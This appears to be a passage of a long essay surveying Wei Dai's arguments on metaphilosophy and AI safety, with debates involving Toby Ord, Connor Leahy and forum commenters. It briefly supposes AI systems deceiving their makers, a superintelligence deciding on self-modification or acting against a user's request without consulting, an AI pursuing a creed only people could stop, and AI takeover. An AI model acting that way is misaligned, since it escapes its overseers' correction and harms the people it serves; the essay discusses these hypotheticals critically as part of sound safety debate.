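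Two LessWrong users discussed whether even one full-time researcher on metaphilosophy would be too many. One argued that the subject belonged in any balanced research portfolio. The other eventually agreed, but wanted a much narrower scope than finding perfect answers to everything. He feared that Dai would construct a problem with no solution, then use the lack of a solution to justify something as drastic as a pause in AI development.

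### Reasons for neglect even if the concern is sound

Leahy expected everyone to die unless people made very rapid progress on government regulation and AI safety. He hoped for a future in which people solve metaphilosophy, but said that "don't go extinct in 5 years" had to come first. Dai answered that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that from a selfish perspective he was more afraid of living in a dystopia run by a superintelligence that was aligned in some narrow technical sense. Leahy thought that ordinary decent values would prevent most such futures, and that much of the danger came from people who try to maximise the good instead of aiming for good enough.

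Dai and Leahy also disagreed about using a pause to gain time. Dai noted that most campaigns for a pause ask for one only until researchers solve alignment. If the pause ends then, every advance in alignment shortens the time left for work on human safety problems. Leahy replied that some extra time is better than none. His view is a good reason for most people to work on extinction first, but not for everybody.

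Leahy also said that talking about metaphilosophy makes people seem weird and therefore less persuasive on more practical matters. When Dai asked whether it had ever backfired on him, Leahy responded with a deliberate caricature, in which someone tells a politician worried about unemployment that the real danger is superintelligences reasoning badly about "acausal alien gods from math-space". That would go badly, but the strangeness comes largely from the examples people on the forums choose. A politician who has to license an insect farm could easily understand why it matters whether insects suffer.

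The field also had no institution to join. Will Aldred, an EA Forum user whom Dai's posts had convinced, said he found it hard to imagine anyone moving into it. It had no research agenda with smaller problems for newcomers, and mentoring programmes for junior researchers did not offer it. Money and social approval drew promising people towards machine-learning work on intent alignment. Dai suggested that a newcomer might train a language model to reason better about philosophy, or devise a way to measure progress, and that grant-makers could fund such work and say so publicly.

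Some readers thought Dai was partly responsible for the neglect. One compared him with Yudkowsky, whose essays and fan fiction attracted a community, although the reader thought its members had produced few results. MIRI had likewise drawn people to alignment theory with a steady stream of papers. The reader thought Dai would have gained at least a small following if he had published regular progress reports on metaphilosophy between the ages of 35 and 45. Another commenter doubted that the neglect needed much explanation, since most ideas from one person without an institution get little uptake.

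Dai's own path suggests another explanation. He moved from an interest in science to metaphilosophy in four steps, and he thought that 90–99% of the remaining people dropped out at each one. At those rates, between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people interested in science would reach metaphilosophy.

People who care about AI can skip most of those steps, but they need an unusual set of beliefs. According to one commenter, they must believe that superhuman AI is coming, that it could turn out very badly or very well depending on its design, and that the first such systems will set the rules for civilisation's future. Few people held all three beliefs, and those who did had many other problems to work on. Some of them looked down on academic philosophy, so they might study the same thing under a name such as "metacognition" without connecting it to Dai's question.

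### Why philosophers stayed away

In October 2025, Dai asked Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, why he was writing essays about the economics of scaling up AI instead of working on philosophical problems in AI safety. Ord said that he divided his research time about evenly between the two. He suspected that the philosophy was generally more important, but visible progress was easier to make on scaling, and more people asked for that work. His job also required him to produce research that a fair number of other people found useful.

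Dai then asked why so few philosophers worked on alignment or closely with alignment researchers. He could name only Amanda Askell, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Ord thought that 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of the possibility and would be unlikely to change subject if they had. Persuading someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation and is especially hard for an outsider to the field.

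That leaves perhaps fifty philosophers who engage with effective altruism or AI safety. Ord thought that some of them had not seen the list of suitable problems that Dai published in 2019, and that others weren't convinced these were the best problems for them. They also lacked credible signs that anyone wanted the work. In Ord's view, AI researchers didn't much want it and probably wouldn't use it when deciding whether to release a system unless its author made a great effort to meet the right people and persuade them.

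Dai compared this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He thought it was worse in one way, because physicists, unlike philosophers, have settled results to teach the engineers.

Ord's explanation accounts well for the 99%, who can't have rejected an argument they never heard. It works less well for the fifty, some of whom knew about the problems and chose to work on others. One philosopher who had moved full time into AI safety explained this choice in the same discussion. He had seriously considered working on Dai's questions and thought they were very important but nearly impossible to settle. He said that someone trying to answer any one of them would have to study at least ten papers, and probably many more, then write something as long as a book, and would probably still not be confident of the answer.

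His example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters*, a book meant to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced few of his colleagues. Parfit could not even persuade the philosopher Bernard Williams that there were normative reasons, considerations that count in favour of an action whatever the agent wants. In some areas, such as population ethics, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unpleasant consequence, so philosophers have to choose which consequence to accept.

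Another participant replied that if the problems are this hard, people should slow down AI development. The philosopher agreed that this would follow if solving them before powerful AI would make the future much better. He was more optimistic than Dai about waiting and then using corrigible AI assistants to help. So his choice was based partly on his own chances of success and partly on his support for leaving the problems for later, and only the second reason counts against Dai's view.

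Dai did not put much weight on philosophers' judgement in any case. He had come to suspect that they underestimate how hard their subject is, because they confidently propose solutions to ancient questions and seldom attack their own ideas. A former philosophy graduate student partly agreed, and said that the job market had rewarded dogmatism. He recalled a professor's cynical theory that authors should never mention an interesting flaw in their argument, because a reviewer who finds it will see an easy paper to write in response and so recommend publication.

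Dai's favourite example of philosophers' poor judgement was Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some people take both because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box, while others take only the closed box because people who do that usually get $1 million. Dai said that philosophers split roughly in half, and he regards taking both as a mistake. A commenter suggested that the two sides might be answering different questions, one about the best action now and the other about the best general rule for making decisions. If so, the split is weaker evidence of incompetence than Dai supposed.

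### Problems that leaders do not see

A few weeks after the exchange with Ord, and partly because of it, Dai wrote *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He was trying to work out why he had felt bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers to do that.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI's release while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release without a solution. Funders and researchers probably can't see the problem either, which is why it is neglected.

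Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as researchers solve a problem that its board understands, which will take five years. The researchers need eight years to solve a second problem that the board does not understand, such as how to tell good moral reasoning from bad. The company will release the AI three years too early. If extra researchers cut the first project to three years, the company will release it five years too early. But if somebody makes the board understand the second problem, the company will wait all eight years.

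Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions to the problems they understand, and several readers doubted that they would. One recalled that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another thought that competition would push companies to release a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, solving a problem that leaders understand is useful and does not bring the release forward, and explaining one they don't yet understand achieves much less than Dai hoped.

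A different objection was that some legible problems have to be solved first. Dai traced it to Christiano, who had defended work on today's models as preparation for controlling stronger ones. Dai would have asked Christiano whether any even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader agreed with Dai's conclusion but not his reason. He thought the larger danger was that popular solutions to legible problems make the illegible ones worse.

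One sceptic asked for examples and suspected that many neglected problems are neglected "for good reason". This is a difficulty for Dai's explanation, because a confused or unimportant problem would also be hard to explain to a company's board. The fact that metaphilosophy is hard to explain therefore isn't evidence that it matters, and only explains how people could ignore it if it does.

The same sceptic thought that people could postpone most of these problems if they had a corrigible AI, but he worried that the public might use its control over the AI to replace right answers with wrong ones. He proposed raising everyone in the world to a high standard of living, testing people everywhere for philosophical talent and isolating the winners from public pressure while they worked. He would check the test by comparing its ranking of known philosophers with the ranking given by independent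 assessors. The assessors would need to recognise good philosophy, an ability that Dai thinks people often lack.

Readers asked for examples, so a few days later Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. It lists more than twenty topics, from probability theory to the way power corrupts people. The post received 139 points on LessWrong, but only 46 points and one comment on the EA Forum. Writing the list made Dai feel somewhat hopeless about explaining all these problems to the people who matter. He hoped that future AI advisers might understand them, but the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he described the problem of making them good at it as "largely still illegible and hence neglected". He thought it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see.

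Dai has also been reluctant to recruit people himself. In 2023 he considered using his fame from cryptography or funding a prize, but decided against both for the time being. He was not used to such work, doubted it would be worthwhile, and feared attracting people who did not think carefully enough. Readers suggested more modest steps, such as regular retreats or a project at a training camp for AI safety researchers, and Leahy told him to found an institution.

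In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, Dai gave another reason for caution. He thought solving metaphilosophy might take at least several decades, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. If a movement did not admit this early on, he wrote, it might fill up with people whose income, status and identity depended on believing they had good solutions.

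## 2024 to 2026: whether AI can take over philosophy, and the case for slowing down

When Shah and Dai argued in 2019 about whether AI would learn philosophy, they had little evidence beyond intuition. Within a few years, anyone could ask a chatbot whether insects matter morally and get a clear, well-organised answer. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below those of doctoral students.

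In January 2024 Dai compared AI doing philosophy to AI generating hands. Image generators could paint convincing faces and landscapes but often gave people six fingers, and he worried that AI's reasoning abilities might be just as uneven. He pictured a saner civilisation in which large numbers of philosophy professors worked with AI researchers, sponsors offered huge prizes for outside ideas, and people debated whether to slow AI down until metaphilosophy caught up.

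### Whether anyone would notice bad philosophy

One commenter asked why philosophical ability would not simply come with training, as a model reads the existing literature and improves from people's ratings of its answers, perhaps with help from methods such as debate and iterated amplification. The commenter also asked whether Dai really expected robots that could tidy any room and do the laundry to arrive before an AI as good as the median Harvard graduate student in philosophy.

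The commenter thought people would notice if the ability failed to appear, because an AI's bad reasoning about ethics would be visible, unlike its deception of its makers. People would then be no more willing to give that AI power than to employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics.

The commenter took more seriously the possibility that people can't tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looks good. But the same is true of other subjects, since an AI could also recommend a bad economic policy that looks good. So the commenter preferred to work on the general problem of training AI to be honest and competent, and saw little reason to single out philosophy.

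Dai replied that he was pretty uncertain about many of these questions, which left a lot of room for risk. On economics, he answered that a country can probably recover from a bad policy, but a philosophical mistake might be permanent. If people became able to lock in their values, for example, many might do it to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He also expected developers to optimise AI for persuasion, and people to have no defence against bad but persuasive arguments.

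The commenter was probably right that people would notice a complete lack of ability, but that is only partly reassuring. Anyone can count fingers, so users notice a badly drawn hand and engineers know what to fix. Once a model writes about ethics as well as a graduate student, it no longer makes most of the mistakes that anyone could see, and the minister still has two fluent essays that disagree about beetles. A general method for rewarding true answers over convincing ones would solve most of Dai's problem, but nobody has one for questions without known answers to check against.

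### Plans for training a philosopher

Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AI to get closer to the answers than people do. One of his reasons is that philosophy needs few experiments, so slow laboratory work would not delay it. Another is that people became able to do philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction, whereas AI developers will be aiming at something much closer to clear thinking. In 2010, Dai had considered that human philosophical ability might be an accident of this kind, but also that it might be rare luck.

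The essay describes a plan called the escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. The developers use the grades to produce AI that is better at philosophy than the graders. That AI grades the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, many philosophers who could not have written Derek Parfit's books can see that the books are good.

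When Forethought interviewed him, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Small errors could also add up. If each generation has a 5% chance of rewarding clever but wrong arguments, the chance of avoiding this for twenty generations is only about 36%. Moorhouse and his guest also discussed how graders who reject conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. For example, philosophers in 1700 might well have marked down an AI for worrying about beetles.

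Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate systems about ethics.

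This cleverly gets around the lack of an answer key, but it tests only the beliefs that affect the score. Two systems could forecast equally well even if only one cares about beetles, because that concern makes no difference to predictions about mathematics or the weather. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem and accepts that getting ethics right may require the right starting intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least be free of ordinary human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

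He also considers the worry that an AI that has never felt pain might be unable to understand why pain is bad. He suggests that it could learn the human view from human writing, and that if this is not enough, people should create conscious AI to do moral reflection. But then they would have to decide how to treat a conscious AI before they had its moral advice.

### Defining what the machine should do

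Graders would have an easier job if someone could define good philosophical reasoning. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In a prize-winning entry, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis argued that the lack of such definitions was the main obstacle to automating these subjects and to expanding research on them.

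Ruthenis thinks the core of philosophical reasoning is finding a new ontology, meaning a small set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately. Chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics has agents, resources and trades. A good ontology lets people make accurate predictions with much less work than a full description would take, and it fits nearly every case in its subject. Phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, did not fit enough cases. Some materials get lighter when they burn, but metals get heavier, so phlogiston would have needed positive weight in some experiments and negative weight in others.

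To make this precise, Ruthenis borrows an idea from John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how minds form abstractions. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about some system, and let H be a short summary. H is a good summary if, for every fact Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other facts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

Once you know H, you learn almost nothing more about Lᵢ from the other facts. For example, if you see how fast one tooth of a spinning gear moves, you can work out how fast the others move. But if you already know the gear's speed, looking at one tooth adds nothing to what you know about the others, so the speed belongs in H.

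On this account, philosophy is the search for H when nobody has it yet. Working out how an asteroid impact would change the weather can be extremely difficult, but it is not philosophy, because scientists already have the concepts. Ruthenis suspects that philosophy involves trying out many possible summaries, using some rules of thumb to narrow the search, and that it requires many concrete examples. He expects human-level AI to be capable of it.

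Dai has long asked for a definition like this, one that a program could check, and it probably describes much of what philosophers did when they founded new sciences. It is less clear how the definition would help with beetles. An AI could treat people's moral judgements about animals and humans, such as pigs, bees and babies, as the facts, and look for the theory that best summarises them. But if most of these people share a prejudice against small creatures, a good summary of their judgements would include it. Ruthenis also takes lasting disagreement among experts as a sign that none of their ontologies is right. This seems reasonable for his example, psychology, but moral disagreement might also come from differences in what people care about.

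### Whether philosophy is just another science

Timothy Williamson, who formerly held Oxford's chair of logic, thinks philosophy is much less special than many philosophers suppose. A LessWrong post of April 2026, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, sets out what this would mean for AI. Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, so theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, philosophers who study knowledge are studying knowledge itself, not the word or the concept, much as ornithologists study birds. He thinks philosophy progresses through small contributions from thousands of people, some of them mediocre.

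If this is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, because the methods overlap. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI could work on separate parts of a problem at once. Ruthenis, by contrast, argues that discoveries of new ontologies often depend on a few particular people, whereas several researchers often make more routine discoveries at about the same time. A million copies of a mediocre philosopher would help a lot if Williamson is right, but much less if Ruthenis is.

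Dai replied that mathematicians have axioms for set theory, and that the universal prior gives a rough formal model of how to learn from evidence. Both are far from perfect, but he sees nothing remotely like them for philosophy. If philosophy were just another science, he asked, why would people understand its nature so much less well than that of other sciences, make slower progress in it, and find it harder to train AI to do it?

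In an earlier discussion of Williamson's view, one critic replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in the list of claims and found that they sounded almost as plausible. The critic thought the argument was mostly about labels, and that what matters for automation is whether mistakes have consequences. An AI that decides quantum mechanics is false won't get very far, but if an AI decides it has a moral duty to spread some strange creed, only people can stop it, and perhaps not for long. Someone replied that the list left out Williamson's actual arguments, including one against using experiments to separate science from philosophy.

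That reply is fair to Williamson, who may well be right that mathematicians and philosophers reason in similar ways. But training depends on being able to tell when the reasoning has succeeded, and mathematicians can agree on that far more often than philosophers can. The post's view seems to have shifted in the same direction. A shorter version about six months earlier leaned towards Williamson, while the post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

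### Waiting for an assistant with no views of its own

Someone who doubts all of these plans can still hope that AI will not need philosophical views. In Dai's discussion with Ord and others in October 2025, the philosopher who had moved into AI safety gave a recent version of deferral. He expects an aligned AI will probably be a corrigible assistant without philosophical views that it wants to act on. He thinks developers should aim for this and probably will.

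People would then use the assistant to map a question. If the minister asked about insects, it would list the possible positions, explain why they cover every option, and give the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. He thinks philosophy has been slow partly because a human philosopher spends a whole career filling in one small part of such a map. Philosophers also make errors, and checking their work takes almost as long as doing it, so their successors can't rely even on the finished part.

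This view is also why he thinks philosophical difficulty adds little to the difficulty of alignment. Dai had asked why philosophers' published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are still around 10%, when most of the philosophical problems are far from solved and AI is advancing quickly. If AI assistants can help with the problems later, there is less reason for a higher estimate.

Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it is enough. If every argument has three replies and the assistant follows them ten steps deep, the map has 88,573 entries. At five minutes each, the minister would need nearly four years of full-time work to read them. She would have to rely on the assistant to choose which branches to show her, and Dai pointed out that an AI may lack the judgement to do this. A better map also might not settle anything, because philosophers who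 have read the same arguments reach different conclusions. Dai expected many people to give up and let the AI decide, especially if AI was also speeding up technology and creating urgent new questions.

The assistant may not be as neutral as the plan suggests, either. Listing the most serious objections to a view requires a philosophical judgement about which ones are serious. Even if the assistant acted on no views of its own, it could influence the minister through what it left out. This influence is weaker than that of an AI that imposes its conclusions, and she could ask several assistants, but assistants that learned from the same books may share the same mistakes.

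Dai has also described a case in which asking people would not work. An otherwise aligned superintelligence has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to bargain with other AI systems, whether to modify itself, and whether to carry out a request that may go against its user's real values. It has no time to consult the user, who may not be good at philosophy anyway, and it can't yet predict accurately what the user would conclude after long thought. An assistant with no views of its own would have no basis for these decisions. Someone who favors deferring to people could answer that people should not let events move that fast, but this is already an argument for slowing down.

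### The long reflection

Dai has argued that some problems may be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for several decades. One is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness. Dai also suspects that advanced AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands in a way no policy can fix, and that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

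By June 2026 Dai had made his case on Forethought's podcast, where one topic was whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophical answers or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions might let people who disagree about whether beetles count morally live together peacefully, but someone would still have to design the institutions and decide that question. In a forum discussion, Dai wrote that building a society able to reach a good future seemed to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone would accept it. The blogger chelsea (2026) found the interview interesting but thought it seemed to assume that there are objective moral truths, which Dai has elsewhere treated as an open question.

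The best-known plan for taking more time is the long reflection, proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could permanently destroy its potential, which Ord calls existential security in his book *The Precipice* (2020). It would then work out what kind of future is worth having before taking any irreversible steps. Dai's five scenarios in 2019 included a version of this plan.

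Ord explained the plan further in July 2026, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). He had always imagined the reflection taking place before anyone built superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. In the meantime, people would use narrower, safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. Ideally, he would give the process thousands of years. He had calculated that people could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable part of the future.

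The economist Robin Hanson and others have criticised the long reflection as a ban on all new technology until people have finished thinking. Ord said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed this. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or find a safer version. He was also wary of giving the process a formal structure, because that could trap people in a mistake.

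### Eight human flaws

Dai himself proposes a "Long Self-Correction." He objects that an "AI pause" doesn't specify how long the pause should last or what it is for. People presumably want a pause to make AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that humans are not safe either, and so can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values. He objects to the term "long reflection" because it suggests that people mainly need more time to think. He believes they have flaws that thinking alone may not fix, and lists eight.

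1. People have no workable moral framework. Judging acts by their consequences, by rules or by the character of the person acting all run into serious problems.
2. People are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They do not realise this. Dai's examples include the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and MIRI in its early years, whose leaders tried to have as much impact as possible while trusting their own philosophical and strategic judgement.
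4. In practice, morality is partly a competition for status, and in most places it discourages careful strategy and philosophy.
5. People care a great deal about power and rank, which one person can gain only if another loses, but they rarely mention this when they discuss AI safety or the long-term future.
6. They are easy to manipulate, and can also mislead themselves, through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality or plausible philosophical systems.
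7. They do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they do not know even in principle how to fix many of the other flaws.
8. They underestimate how many flaws there are and how they interact, so they put too much trust in partial solutions, such as making AI corrigible or making sure the right people win the AI race.

The seventh flaw is the old problem of metaphilosophy, now one item in a longer list. Dai chose flaws that seemed hard to fix even with the help of AI or more intelligent people. In 2013 he had wanted humanity to become much smarter before building a Friendly AI, so he now seems to expect less from intelligence alone.

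He bases his hope on history. People have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, although nobody really knows how. If they preserve the conditions that made this progress possible, and give nobody the power to end it, they may eventually be justified in reshaping the universe, though he does not promise that this will work.

### Whether the two proposals differ

Ord mostly agreed with Dai, so he did not see the two proposals as alternatives. He pointed out that most of the flaws concern people's ability to gain knowledge, so correcting them would be part of the long reflection. He also shared, almost exactly, Dai's hope that people would continue a slow and poorly understood process. He added that people would need to learn more science to understand what the future could contain and the drawbacks of each path.

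Dai was surprised, because *The Precipice* had seemed much more optimistic and had mentioned hardly any of the eight flaws. Ord said his views had become sharper since then but had not fundamentally changed, and that he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote the book. He was very sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced, partly because he was not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. His doubt is reasonable, since there are no better philosophers to compare humans with. Dai might answer that humans are bad at philosophy relative to their own confidence, which is often far greater than their record justifies.

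Ord and Dai disagreed about the order. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first, build good defences against new ones, and then reflect. Dai thought people couldn't be secure until they had corrected most of their flaws, because those flaws could ruin the process of reflection. People might drift towards wrong values that they could never escape, or stop reflecting too early because they were overconfident. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and admitted that removing every trap first was a simplification.

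Even a 1% chance in each century that the process goes permanently wrong would add up to about 26% over three thousand years. As evidence that the risk is low, Ord points out that humanity improved over the last three thousand years, when few people were free to think about these questions and many of them were cut off from one another. But nobody in that period had the means to make a mistake permanent for everyone, so the record is better evidence that people learn than that they couldn't now be trapped in a mistake.

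### Objections to a long correction

Several readers wanted a better name. "Correction" reminded some of prisons or Orwell, and one suggested "long healing". Dai wanted the name to sound somewhat negative, because he thinks people are starting from a very flawed state. A LessWrong moderator curated the post, which is more recognition than most of Dai's writing on metaphilosophy has received.

One critic thought technology explained moral progress. Machines had made slavery less useful to the rich and given people time to think about ethics, and television had made it more rewarding to look kind in public. The critic thought people had hardly changed underneath, as their treatment of animals showed. If the critic is right, the progress Dai wants to continue might stall once people limited the technology that drove it. Ord's version of a slowdown would have less of this problem because it would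 delay only the most radical inventions.

Another commenter doubted that any method of reflection would lead people to their true values, since someone who learns many facts before working out ethics could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn them. Like Dai in 2018, the commenter also distrusted moral intuitions about unfamiliar situations, and gave the example of a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. She can change course, but a civilisation that had filled the universe with machinery for producing happiness could not. The commenter would therefore start with changes that almost everybody accepts, such as ending poverty, and avoid pursuing any set of values too hard. This caution is compatible with Dai's plan and would make the plan's failure less dangerous.

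A more basic objection is that people may not need to become much better. One reader thought that humanity corrects itself by trial and error as long as its mistakes are small and slow enough to survive. On this view, people only need to prevent the few mistakes that nobody could reverse, such as an AI takeover, and the rest will follow by default. This goal is much easier to explain to a government, but people would still have to agree on which mistakes are irreversible, which is easy for an AI takeover but harder for something like bringing beetle farms along when settling the galaxy.

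Someone else asked how people would know when humans had become safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and thought this made the plan unworkable. Dai's post gives no test. It describes a point at which people could rightly justify reshaping the universe, but they would have to judge for themselves when they had reached it, and he lists overconfidence in their own judgement among their flaws. A shorter pause with a definite end, such as a solution to intent alignment, would be easier to negotiate, but it would end before people had dealt with most of the flaws on his list.

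The most practical criticism came from a reader who thought Dai's list left out the most important flaw. People are bad at coordinating on a large scale over a long time, as climate change shows, and Dai mentions this only in passing, among the problems he left off the list. The reader believed most of the other flaws would disappear on closer inspection or could wait. For example, respect for institutions might hold society together even when their reports are mediocre, so correcting people's habits of deference could do harm. But without coordination, nobody can stop a rival from building superintelligence, and neither a long reflection nor a long correction can begin.
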